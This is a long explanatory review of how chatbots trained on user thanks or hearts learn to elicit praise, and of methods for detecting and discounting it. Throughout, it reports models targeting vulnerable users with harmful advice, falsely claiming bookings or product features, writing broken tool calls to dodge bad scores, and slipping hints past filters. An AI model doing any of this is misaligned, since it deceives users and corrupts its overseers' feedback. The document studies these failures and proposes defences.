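The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the weakness into the users. They told the rating model what each user wanted, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for harmful actions to feel good afterwards. This makes it less surprising that the model learned to exploit these users.

Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to react this way, since the model learned to target such users even when they made up only 2% of the total. They give several reasons to expect such a minority. People like having their views confirmed, they rate replies before the consequences arrive, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may even reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers also say they aimed to show that this behaviour can arise in plausible settings, not to estimate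 how often it would.

This argument addresses how many gameable users there are, but it is less convincing about how clearly they stand out and how much feedback they give. The simulated users rated every reply, and the gameable ones consistently rewarded encouragement. At Meta, people gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. If 2% of users were gameable and gave hearts at that rate, they would give only about 20 hearts per million replies, some of them for good answers. A large service could still collect enough over time, but learning would probably be slower and less precise than in the simulation.

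In three of the four settings, the rating model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that training started from. Some of the rise in ratings could therefore be user-simulator hacking, in which a policy learns the quirks of one simulator. Even so, the published conversations clearly show harmful advice.

In a related experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied real people who evaluated answers to factual and coding questions. According to Williams and colleagues, it showed that training on evaluators' feedback can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues consider evaluators harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator and can only learn tricks that work on people in general. If they are right, the effect on real users would be at least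 as large.

That argument is sound for targeting, but users can see the results of an answer, which evaluators cannot. A programmer who runs the code finds out whether it works, and a diner who goes to the restaurant finds out whether there is a table. If the product records feedback after users see the results, they may be harder to fool than evaluators.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think such training could have contributed to one case, in which a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. The link is speculative, since nobody has compared the chatbot with a version trained without user feedback. Companion apps may also attract more people in distress, which would make such cases more likely there regardless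 of how the chatbots were trained.

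## When in general does a learner gain by influencing its own feedback?

A learner gains by influencing its own feedback when its output can improve the feedback without improving the work, and when training rewards the learner for the better feedback. Examples include a chatbot that asks for thanks and a news site that changes its readers' tastes to make their clicks easier to predict.

### Two paths from the reply to the reward

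The problem is easiest to see in a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. A chatbot's reply determines how good the answer is, the quality of the answer affects how the user reacts, and a detector turns the reaction into reward:

$$\text{reply} \to \text{quality} \to \text{reaction} \to \text{reward}$$

People also react to parts of a reply that have nothing to do with its quality, so there is a shorter path:

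$$\text{reply} \to \text{reaction} \to \text{reward}$$

A model can change the user's reaction directly, without making the answer any better, by asking for thanks, flattering the user, saying a needless goodbye or falsely claiming that a booking went through.

Let p be the chance of thanks, q the quality of the answer, and e everything else in the reply that sways the user. A small change in the reply then changes the chance of thanks by about

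$$\Delta p \approx \frac{\partial p}{\partial q}\,\Delta q + \frac{\partial p}{\partial e}\,\Delta e$$

Training pushes up the total, so a gain through e counts as much as an equal gain through q. In the example with four kinds of reply, asking for thanks gained about twice as much as giving a better answer. A worse answer can still raise the total if the gain through e exceeds the loss through q. Training would favour quality alone only if the effect through e were always zero, which would require users who respond only to quality or a model that can't vary anything else.

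### Control and information

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses diagrams of this kind to work out which things a learner can gain by controlling. The learner may gain by controlling anything on a path of arrows from its action to its reward. But if every path from that thing to the reward runs through the learner's own later actions, the learner gains only information by influencing it.

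A chatbot might ask, "Which flour do you use?" and use the answer to improve its next reply. The line "Please reply with a thank you" prompts a message that raises the reward without the chatbot doing anything more. Everitt and Hutter call this incentive to control something, rather than just learn from it, a tampering incentive. One message can serve both purposes. If the detector counts any friendly answer as positive, the question about flour also earns reward directly.

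They also distinguish reward gaming, in which a learner exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, from reward tampering, in which it changes the process. Feedback tampering is reward tampering that targets the feedback from which the reward function learns. The learner might manipulate a user into giving feedback that raises the reward but doesn't benefit the user, or prevent the user from giving feedback at all. Developers collect live feedback partly to stop reward gaming, since users can mark down each exploit as it appears, but live feedback also lets the learner gain by influencing users.

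In this scheme, the category of a request for thanks depends on how training uses the thanks. If the thanks keep updating a reward model, the request is feedback tampering. If a detector converts each message directly into reward, the message is the input to the reward function, and the request is closer to what Everitt and Hutter call input tampering. Their example is an agent that collects diamonds and can, in effect, tape a picture of one to its camera lens. If a fixed reward model merely overrates replies that contain requests, the policy is exploiting an error in that model.

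### When a learner can choose what it learns

A learner can also treat thanks as evidence of what the user wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that find out their goal while already pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and takes the answer as final. The child would earn a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

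Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To define it, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let the learning process ρ assign a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each possible reward function R. Let ξ stand for the learner's initial beliefs about its environment. The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m in the history, the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,\sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

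is the same for every policy π. Whatever the learner does, it ends up on average with the same blend of goals. If some policy can shift the blend, the process is riggable.

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that some rule η links each possible environment μ to the right reward function, and that for every history

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

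In an uninfluenceable process, facts outside the learner's control determine the goal, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals what both think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap which side's win is rewarded, but not which side it plays. The chance that a white win is rewarded stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the program makes the swap, it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

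To apply this to thanks, suppose a chatbot has to determine whether the woman with the dense bread wants a quick tip or a thorough diagnosis. It gives her a tip and checks whether she thanks it. In this invented example, half of such users want tips. Without a request for thanks, 80% of users who want tips say thanks for one, as do 20% of those who want a diagnosis. With a request, the figures are 95% and 85%. The table shows the probability that the chatbot ends up assigning, on average, to the user wanting tips.

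| How the chatbot interprets thanks | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks prove that the user wants tips, silence the opposite | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Requested thanks count like spontaneous ones (0.80 after thanks, 0.20 after silence) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Bayes' rule with the correct figures for each case | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The top two rules are riggable. If serving a user who wants tips is worth 10 and serving one who wants a diagnosis is worth 1, asking for thanks raises the expected reward under the top rule from 5.5 to 9.1 without changing what the user wants. Under the last rule, a request can't shift the average, and it makes thanks less informative. The chatbot is 80% sure the user wants tips after spontaneous thanks, but only 53% sure after requested thanks.

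The last rule works only if the chatbot has the right figures for how people respond to requests. Everitt and Hutter make the same point with an agent that can consult an expert and a fool. If its designers rate both as equally credible, it may ask both and average their answers.

A riggable learner can also gain by not asking for feedback. In one simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would have said "doctor". The learner avoided them and went straight for the banker's money, because its goal stayed half banker and half doctor if it never asked. Its reward was 4.9 when measured by its own goal, but −0.1 when measured by the correct one. A chatbot that treats the absence of complaints as partial success could similarly gain by never asking whether its tip worked.

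These definitions apply only when a system treats feedback as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know. If the developer defines the goal as receiving thanks, the system has nothing left to learn about its goal, and asking users for thanks is an efficient way to reach it. The learning process is then formally uninfluenceable, and the fault is in the developer's choice of goal.

For systems that do learn their goal from users, Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. They compare telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can't affect the contents in the first case, but in the second it can write them itself. They also cite an algorithm that is supposed to ask the user for a secret password but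 earns reward when the user types it correctly, so it gains by telling the user the password. A chatbot rewarded for thanks does much the same when it asks users to say "thank you".

### Changing who gives the feedback

A learner can also improve its feedback by changing its audience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. A news site that predicts clicks can score better by predicting its current readers' clicks more accurately, by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by narrowing readers' interests.

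Requests for thanks could have a similar effect. Suppose half of a chatbot's users thank it 40% of the time when asked, and the other half 20% of the time. If the second group get annoyed and leave, the rate of thanks rises from 30% to 40%, even though neither the chatbot's replies nor the remaining users have changed.

Krueger and colleagues point out that such an incentive can exist without affecting behaviour. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the training method would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

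"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" tests whether learners will influence their own future rewards, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The training method counts only the current round, so the learner should defect. If it cooperates, training has revealed the incentive to influence future rewards. Ordinary learners almost always defected. Many cooperated when population-based training was added, although the rewards were the same. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Another method, Q-learning, led to cooperation 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. Q-learning tended to repeat its moves, so a cooperative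 move often followed another and was credited with the reward the earlier one had produced.

In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the click predictions faster but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that articles changed readers, the result shows that selection can strengthen the effect but not how large the effect would be on a real site. They tried to prevent the effect by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

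Chatbot developers also select among versions. If they test several for a week and keep the one with the best reactions, they could favour a version that drives away ungrateful users, even if each version's training counts only the next message. This is an analogy, since the experiments didn't involve chatbots. A model can learn to ask for thanks without this selection, because the thanks come in the very next message. But an incentive doesn't guarantee that a model learns the behaviour. Everitt and Hutter regard incentives as a guide to what very capable learners would do, and note that actual behaviour also depends on the training method, the data and chance.

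### Praise as a message and praise as a quantity

When parents give a toddler candy for using the toilet, the child could conclude that using the toilet is right, or that it is a good way to get candy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe a learner of each kind. One treats praise as a message about the behaviour π* that the teacher wants. After feedback f for actions a in situations s, it updates its beliefs by

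$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\,\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The other treats praise as a quantity to collect, and chooses actions to maximise

$$f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later praise count for less. Requested thanks show how far the two learners can diverge. People often comply whether or not they liked the answer, so a learner that interprets praise and knows this will barely change its beliefs. A learner that collects praise adds the full amount to its total.

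Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Participants rewarded and punished virtual dogs that moved along a path. Some dogs followed a preset program, and learning algorithms controlled the others. People strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages. Recipients also seem to interpret punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

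A user who types "Thanks, this solves it" is probably also trying to communicate something, but the training program adds the comment to a total. The comparison is inexact because the participants knew they were teaching, while many chatbot users are only being polite.

### Undoing a step to earn the praise again

The difference is clearest in what Ho and colleagues call a positive reward cycle. An owner wants her dog Fido to walk along a path into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for each step towards the door. Fido learns the route if he takes the biscuits as a message about where to go, but if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he keeps stepping forward and back and never goes inside.

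With a reward of +1 on every second step and a discount of 0.9, this loop is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.3$$

If the house is three steps away, walking straight in earns only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A program learning to ride a bicycle had the same problem. It earned reward for progress towards a goal and ended up riding in a loop.

A coding assistant could do something similar by fixing a bug, receiving thanks, then breaking the code again and fixing it a second time. Less obviously, it could leave a second bug in the code and get thanked again for fixing it later. Training reinforces either plan only if it gives the damaging reply some credit for later thanks, and *OpenClaw-RL* does not do this.

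Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to add rewards for progress without creating loops. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the ordinary reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the start of the path has a potential of 0 and the next step a potential of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Stepping forward then earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, as before. Stepping back costs 1.11, which is worth 1 after a discount of one step, so each round trip is worth

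$$1 - 0.9 \times 1.11 = 0$$

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n moves, the intermediate potentials drop out and the added rewards sum to

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials have an upper limit, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and every route gets the same total added reward. The added rewards therefore can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

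For thanks to work like this, a user who thanked the assistant for fixing a bug would have to notice if the bug returned, and then take back slightly more thanks than they gave. People rarely withdraw thanks in ordinary conversation, and silence usually scores zero. A program could calculate such a reward more easily, for instance from the number of software tests the code passes.

The potential Φ would also have to measure the state of the user's problem, not the user's mood. Conversations end, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains unless the designer sets the final potential to zero. If it remains and Φ measures how pleased the user sounds, a model could still gain by asking for thanks just before the end. If the final potential is zero, the added rewards speed up learning but don't favour any policy over another. A developer would then need another reward to define a good answer, so this method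 can't make thanks safe as the only reward.

### Influence that users want

Users want some kinds of influence. If a chatbot clearly explains how flour affects bread, the woman may thank it because she now understands why her loaves were dense. People use tutoring and therapy programs because they want to change. Krueger and colleagues want to remove the incentive for systems to change people's preferences without creating an incentive to keep those preferences fixed, since good arguments and evidence should still be able to change them.

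Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the case in which a system can change the standards by which people judge it. They write θ for everything in a person's mind that affects the judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his first exposure to them is worth −100 to him. It turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur

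$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he didn't want this at the start.

Judging everything by Bob's final standards makes matters worse, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues compare this with ordinary RLHF, in which people judge a reply after it has affected them. A user who thanks the system is also judging the reply after it has affected them. Judging by Bob's initial standards creates the opposite problem. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

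Counting reward over a shorter period doesn't reliably stop a learner from influencing its feedback. It removes the incentive for slow persuasion, but clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system has an incentive to avoid it only if it counts later reward. The same is true of requests for thanks if they gradually annoy people.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Under one of the cautious ones, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would like its results at least as much as the results of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. It could also rule out a good tutor if the student would at some point have preferred to be left alone.

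Good influence is hard to separate from bad because the same mathematics can describe both. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. The two-path diagram has the same problem, since someone has to decide what counts as quality. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that most people's first loaves are dense, and she feels better and thanks it. If the claim is true and she wanted reassurance, the thanks came by the path through quality. If it is false, or if she wanted a better loaf, the chatbot has only lowered her standards. A request for thanks is easier to classify, because it changes neither her bread nor what she knows about it.

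## How can developers tell earned praise from elicited praise and reward only the first?

Developers can compare users' thanks with a measure that asking for thanks doesn't affect, such as an expert's grade of the same answer or, for baking advice, how the user's next loaf turned out. They can also remove the request from some replies and see how much less often users thank the model. Keeping elicited praise out of the reward is harder than measuring it, because if developers discount praise that follows a request, the model can switch to hints that developers overlook.

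### Counting phrases

The easiest check is to count replies that contain a request for feedback or a goodbye. Developers can have a program do this for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, using the same questions every time. In live use, the program can also count thanks per conversation.

A word list misses requests in unfamiliar wording, so a judge model can count them instead. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations. A judge model checked the replies for nine unwanted behaviours, including flattery and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation or bring users back beyond what they asked for. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of its checks, and Grok-4.7, 19 months later, failed 13.8%. The models' ranking barely changed with a different judge, so this method seems stable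 enough for comparing checkpoints.

A developer would have to add a category for requests for thanks and test longer conversations, where Huang and colleagues found higher failure rates. They published the opening messages but kept the longer conversations private as a test set. Developers need a private set too, because a model trained on the test questions may behave well only on those.

Messages that thank the model are harder to count automatically than messages that request something. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. GPT-4o-mini matched their labels on only 55% of the messages, even with an improved prompt. Developers who rely on automatic labels should therefore check a sample by hand at each checkpoint.

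### Comparing thanks with grades

Suppose experts grade a random sample of answers without knowing which ones users gave thanks for. Let p be the share of answers with grade g, and t the share of those answers that get thanks, with a prime for the values after training. The change in the overall rate of thanks then splits into two sums:

$$\Delta = \sum_g (p'_g - p_g)\,t_g \;+\; \sum_g p'_g\,(t'_g - t_g)$$

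The left-hand sum is the change in the rate of thanks that better or worse answers would have caused if users had kept thanking each grade of answer at the old rate. The right-hand sum is the change in thanks for answers of the same grade. In the invented example with four kinds of reply, training at β = 0.05 raised the rate of thanks by 7.8 percentage points, of which better answers account for only 0.2.

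In that example, the remaining 7.6 points come from requests, but real data would be less clear. A warmer tone that users value but the grade ignores would also raise thanks among answers with the same grade, as would a change in who uses the chatbot. Users can also sincerely praise an answer that deserves a bad grade. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful output.

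Grading takes experts' time, and it can still fail if a policy learns habits that both users and graders overrate, such as sounding confident. But comparing grades with user reactions would have exposed the problem in the models Meta trained on heart reactions, which received more hearts as their helpfulness scores fell. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends using predicted hearts to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

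### Removing the request from half the replies

A randomised test can show how many thanks a request causes. When the bread chatbot ends a reply with "If this was useful, please reply with a thank you!", a program detects the line before the user sees it. The program then deletes it from half of such replies, chosen at random. The two groups of replies are otherwise alike on average, so the effect of the request is

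$$P(\text{thanks} \mid \text{request kept}) - P(\text{thanks} \mid \text{request deleted})$$

For a good answer in the invented example, this is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If everyone who would have said thanks without the request still does so after it, a third of the thanks that follow the request are earned. The developer should also compare complaints and return visits, since a request can annoy people who still comply.

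The program also has to delete the line from the conversation history, or the model may refer to a request the user never saw. If earlier requests affect how people respond to later ones, the developer should assign each user, rather than each reply, to a group.

At Meta, such a test could have separated the effect of the goodbyes from that of the warmer tone.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an easier kind of removal that doesn't involve live users. They used behaviour such as reading time, clicks and the next search to predict how satisfied people were with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. These signals are ambiguous. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a linked page may be there because the summary was lacking or because it made them curious.

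To find the signals that mattered, the researchers had a language model estimate satisfaction from 1 to 5, then deleted one signal from its input and had it estimate again. They repeated each estimate three times and kept a signal j if deleting it changed the average by at least one point:

$$|\bar{y}_{\text{without } j} - \bar{y}_{\text{all}}| \;\ge\; 1$$

The researchers then trained a smaller model to interpret the remaining signals. Its predictions correlated at 0.464 with users' own ratings, compared with 0.427 when the researchers did not filter the signals first.

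A developer could delete "thank you" from a logged conversation in the same way and see whether the estimated satisfaction drops. A large drop means the estimate depends heavily on a phrase the model can request. This test measures how the predictor responds to the phrase. To measure how users respond to a request, the developer can delete the request before they see it. Deleting phrases from the log can also miss signals that duplicate each other. If a user writes "thank you" and adds a smiling emoji, deleting either one may leave the estimate unchanged.

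### How many replies does a test need?

To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

replies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. From Meta's base rate of about 0.1%, a 10% rise in hearts would bring the rate to 0.11%, so

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0021}{0.0001^2} \approx 1.65 \text{ million}$$

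The table applies the formula to other cases. The last row uses the invented example.

| Comparison | Rates | Replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts rise by 2% | 0.1% and 0.102% | 39.6 million |
| Hearts rise by 10% | 0.1% and 0.11% | 1.65 million |
| Hearts rise by 28% | 0.1% and 0.128% | 228,000 |
| Use of "bye" in Meta's baseline and moderate versions | 0.72% and 2.0% | 1,300 |
| Thanks for a good answer, without and with a request | 10% and 30% | 59 |

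Meta's live test used at least a million prompts per version. With a million, Meta would have had about a 59% chance of detecting a 10% rise in hearts. This calculation assumes that replies are independent. If each user accounts for 20 replies and reactions from the same user have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of replies nearly doubles, to 3.2 million per version.

Small drifts can go unnoticed for a long time. If each new version raises hearts by 2% through some harmless-looking habit, no ordinary test will detect the change. Ten such versions raise hearts by 22%, which a test can detect with about 360,000 replies per group, but only if the developer still has the original version for comparison. The developer can keep an old version in service for a few users, but those users would miss the improvements.

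Developers can detect a change in the model's words with far fewer replies than a change in hearts, because the words change more. A removal test also needs fewer replies, since it uses only those that contain the suspicious line. The model imagined earlier asks for a heart in 1% of its replies and gets one from 3% of those users. A removal test on it needs about 280 replies with a request in each group, which takes 56,000 ordinary replies to collect. Comparing its hearts with its predecessor's would take about 200,000 replies from each model.

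### Discounting thanks that follow a request

Developers can also use the removal test to estimate how much to discount requested thanks. But as the invented example showed, a discount that suits good answers can still leave the model a reason to ask for thanks after poor ones. Pooling good and poor answers in equal numbers doesn't fix this. Users would give thanks 25% of the time with the request and 6% without it, so requested thanks would get a weight of 0.24, which is still too high for poor answers. A separate discount for each grade of answer solves the problem, but developers then have to grade the answers.

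The simplest alternative is to ignore all thanks that follow a request. This loses some earned thanks, which are already scarce. The training program should still keep any complaints, because if it discards the whole example, the model can avoid bad scores by adding a request to answers that are likely to fail. Cursor's coding model did something similar when it learned to write broken tool calls on hard tasks.

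The obvious way for a model to get around both rules is to hint. "I really hope this saves your next loaf" doesn't ask for anything, but many people would reply with thanks. If the program that detects requests misses the hint, those thanks count in full and hints become more common. Williams and colleagues saw the same thing with judge-model filters, where training moved the model towards whatever the filter accepted. Developers can look for hints by deleting the last sentence, whatever it says, from a random sample of replies. If thanks fall sharply when the deleted sentences had no useful content, someone should read those sentences. This test can't isolate the effect of a warm tone throughout a reply, because there is no single sentence to delete.

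A developer can also have the interface, rather than the model, ask for feedback. The search company that supplied data to Wang, Shi and colleagues showed a card under the summary that asked users for a score from 1 to 5 and their reasons for it. A language model wrote the summary but controlled neither the card's wording nor when it appeared. Such cards interrupt people, and many will ignore them. A chatbot could also learn to write "If a survey appears, five stars would mean a lot", so the developer still has to count the chatbot's requests for praise.

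Switching to another user reaction may only change which habit the model learns. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots that used different signals from logged conversations. Choosing replies that people were likely to answer produced controversial messages most often, perhaps because provocation draws a response. Selecting for joyful reactions and longer user answers cut the share of controversial messages from the baseline's 17% to 8.5%. But selecting for positive sentiment and length led to many more off-topic questions.

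### Comparing replies from the same stage

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts users' messages to ChatGPT into categories, notes that users often express gratitude at the end of a successful exchange. A program that compares the thanks given to closing and opening replies will therefore favour replies that say goodbye, the bias that both Meta teams found. It can avoid this by scoring each reply against the average for replies at the same stage of a conversation.

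The stage of a conversation should be defined only by what came before the reply, such as the number of turns so far and whether the user has said that the problem is solved. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) controlled for each message's relative position in its conversation, and found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest. But relative position depends on when the conversation ends, which the reply can influence. If a needless goodbye ends a conversation after two turns, a program that uses relative position will treat the goodbye as a closing reply and compare it with other goodbyes.

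Smaller comparison groups make the averages noisier, so this method needs more data. A model could also steer the conversation in an earlier reply to a stage where good scores are easier to get. The method does nothing about direct requests for thanks, which can work at any stage.

### Asking someone else

A grader who isn't part of the conversation has no reason to thank the chatbot out of politeness. If a program also deletes flattery and requests for praise from the reply before the grader sees it, the grade depends more on the answer.

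Outside graders may not know what the user needed, though, and an experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. They took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two new versions of each, one using the complaint and one using only the original request. A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the version written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. An outside grader could thus mark down a reply for meeting a need the grader doesn't know about.

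Showing the grader the rest of the conversation would help, but the user's thanks may then influence the grade. A program could remove the thanks and leave the complaints and corrections. Human graders are expensive, and a model can still learn to convince them of things that aren't true. A judge model is cheaper, but instructions in the reply could influence its grade.

### Asking later

The woman with the dense bread can judge the advice better after she bakes her next loaf. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, studied this idea with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

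In the shopping task, a simulated customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. After talking with the chatbot, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. Some chatbots were trained on ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A language model played the customer and simulated the outcome.

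The researchers used a fixed rule to measure the real benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,500 and $1,800, buying the more expensive one scores 0.83.

A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings had an average benefit of −0.71, although customers gave it nearly the highest possible ratings. It falsely told customers that products had the features they needed. Training on ratings given in hindsight raised the benefit to +0.18. The benefit was still +0.12 when the small chatbot model itself simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't need to be very accurate.

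The explanation lies in what the reply can influence. Let U(s) be the benefit to the customer if the true state of the world is s, for instance if the television lacks 8K. An immediate rating reflects the benefit the customer expects, and a later one reflects the benefit under the simulated facts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here b stands for the customer's beliefs, z for their state of mind after the conversation, and P for the simulator's probabilities. A false claim about the television changes b, but it doesn't change P as long as the simulator never sees the conversation.

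The researchers also tested two chatbots on 200 people, using a newer base model and answers generated in advance.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on those ratings, they also did not correlate significantly with the benefit. The shopping was imaginary and covered only ten scenarios, so the size of the effect may differ in real use.

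Asking real users later has costs that the simulation avoids. If one user in 20 answers a question the next day, the developer needs 20 times as many conversations to get the same number of ratings as when everyone answers. A company that updates its model every few hours would also have to wait. And some consequences come later still. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in benefit between two policies can be wrong by at most

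$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the benefit at each step and γ the discount on later steps. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for no steps, 3.1 for ten and under 0.05 for 50.

A model could still get around delayed ratings by steering users away from decisions that would expose a bad answer. In the experiment, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating. Similarly, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained learned to talk users out of bookings that would fail. A chatbot could also ask users in advance to leave a good rating the next day.

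### Rules for people who ask for ratings

Online platforms and regulators have for years dealt with people who solicit reactions. In 2017, Facebook began to demote posts that asked for likes, shares or comments to gain a wider audience. Silverman and Huang (2017) announced the change in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* and gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Snopes (2017) lists other kinds, such as asking people to vote with Facebook's reaction buttons or offering a prize for sharing. Posts that ask for help, advice or recommendations are exempt, so people can still ask others to share a missing-child notice.

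Facebook's staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that detects this "engagement bait". The company showed such posts to fewer people and demoted pages more heavily if they kept posting them. Silverman and Huang give no figures for the effect. Facebook later extended the rule to comments and to the audio in videos, which suggests that people were also using bait in places the first version didn't cover.

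This is close to discounting requested thanks, because Facebook lowers the benefit of asking without trying to judge which likes were sincere. The exemption also applies to chatbots, which should be able to ask which flour someone uses, or whether a repair worked, without losing reward. But a model could use such questions as bait, for example by asking "Did that fix it?" only when the user already sounds pleased. A developer would have to check when the model asks as well as what it asks.

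US law is narrower. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) covers fake reviews, buying positive or negative reviews, reviews by company insiders, and suppression of bad reviews, among other practices. None of its section headings concerns simply asking a customer for a review. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), conduct outside the rule may still be unlawful if it is unfair or deceptive.

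According to FTC staff, the rule took effect on 21 October 2024 and lets courts fine companies for knowing violations. A standard letter, the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), gives recipients five business days to describe how they will comply. The letter is evidence of enforcement, but it doesn't show whether reviews have become more honest.

Two of the prohibitions suggest behaviors to look for in a chatbot. Offering the rest of a recipe in return for a "thank you" resembles buying a positive review, and discouraging an unhappy user from pressing thumbs-down resembles suppressing a negative one. Both can raise the score without the chatbot openly asking for praise, so a developer should count them separately.

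The penalties carry over less well. A company can read a rule and change its behaviour before anyone fines it, whereas a model learns from a penalty only after it has produced the behaviour and the training program has detected it. A standard that penalises only knowing violations doesn't fit either, because a model can learn to elicit praise without intending to. The training program has to lower the score whenever it detects the behaviour, whatever purpose appears in the model's written reasoning.

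## Which changes to the training objective remove the incentive?

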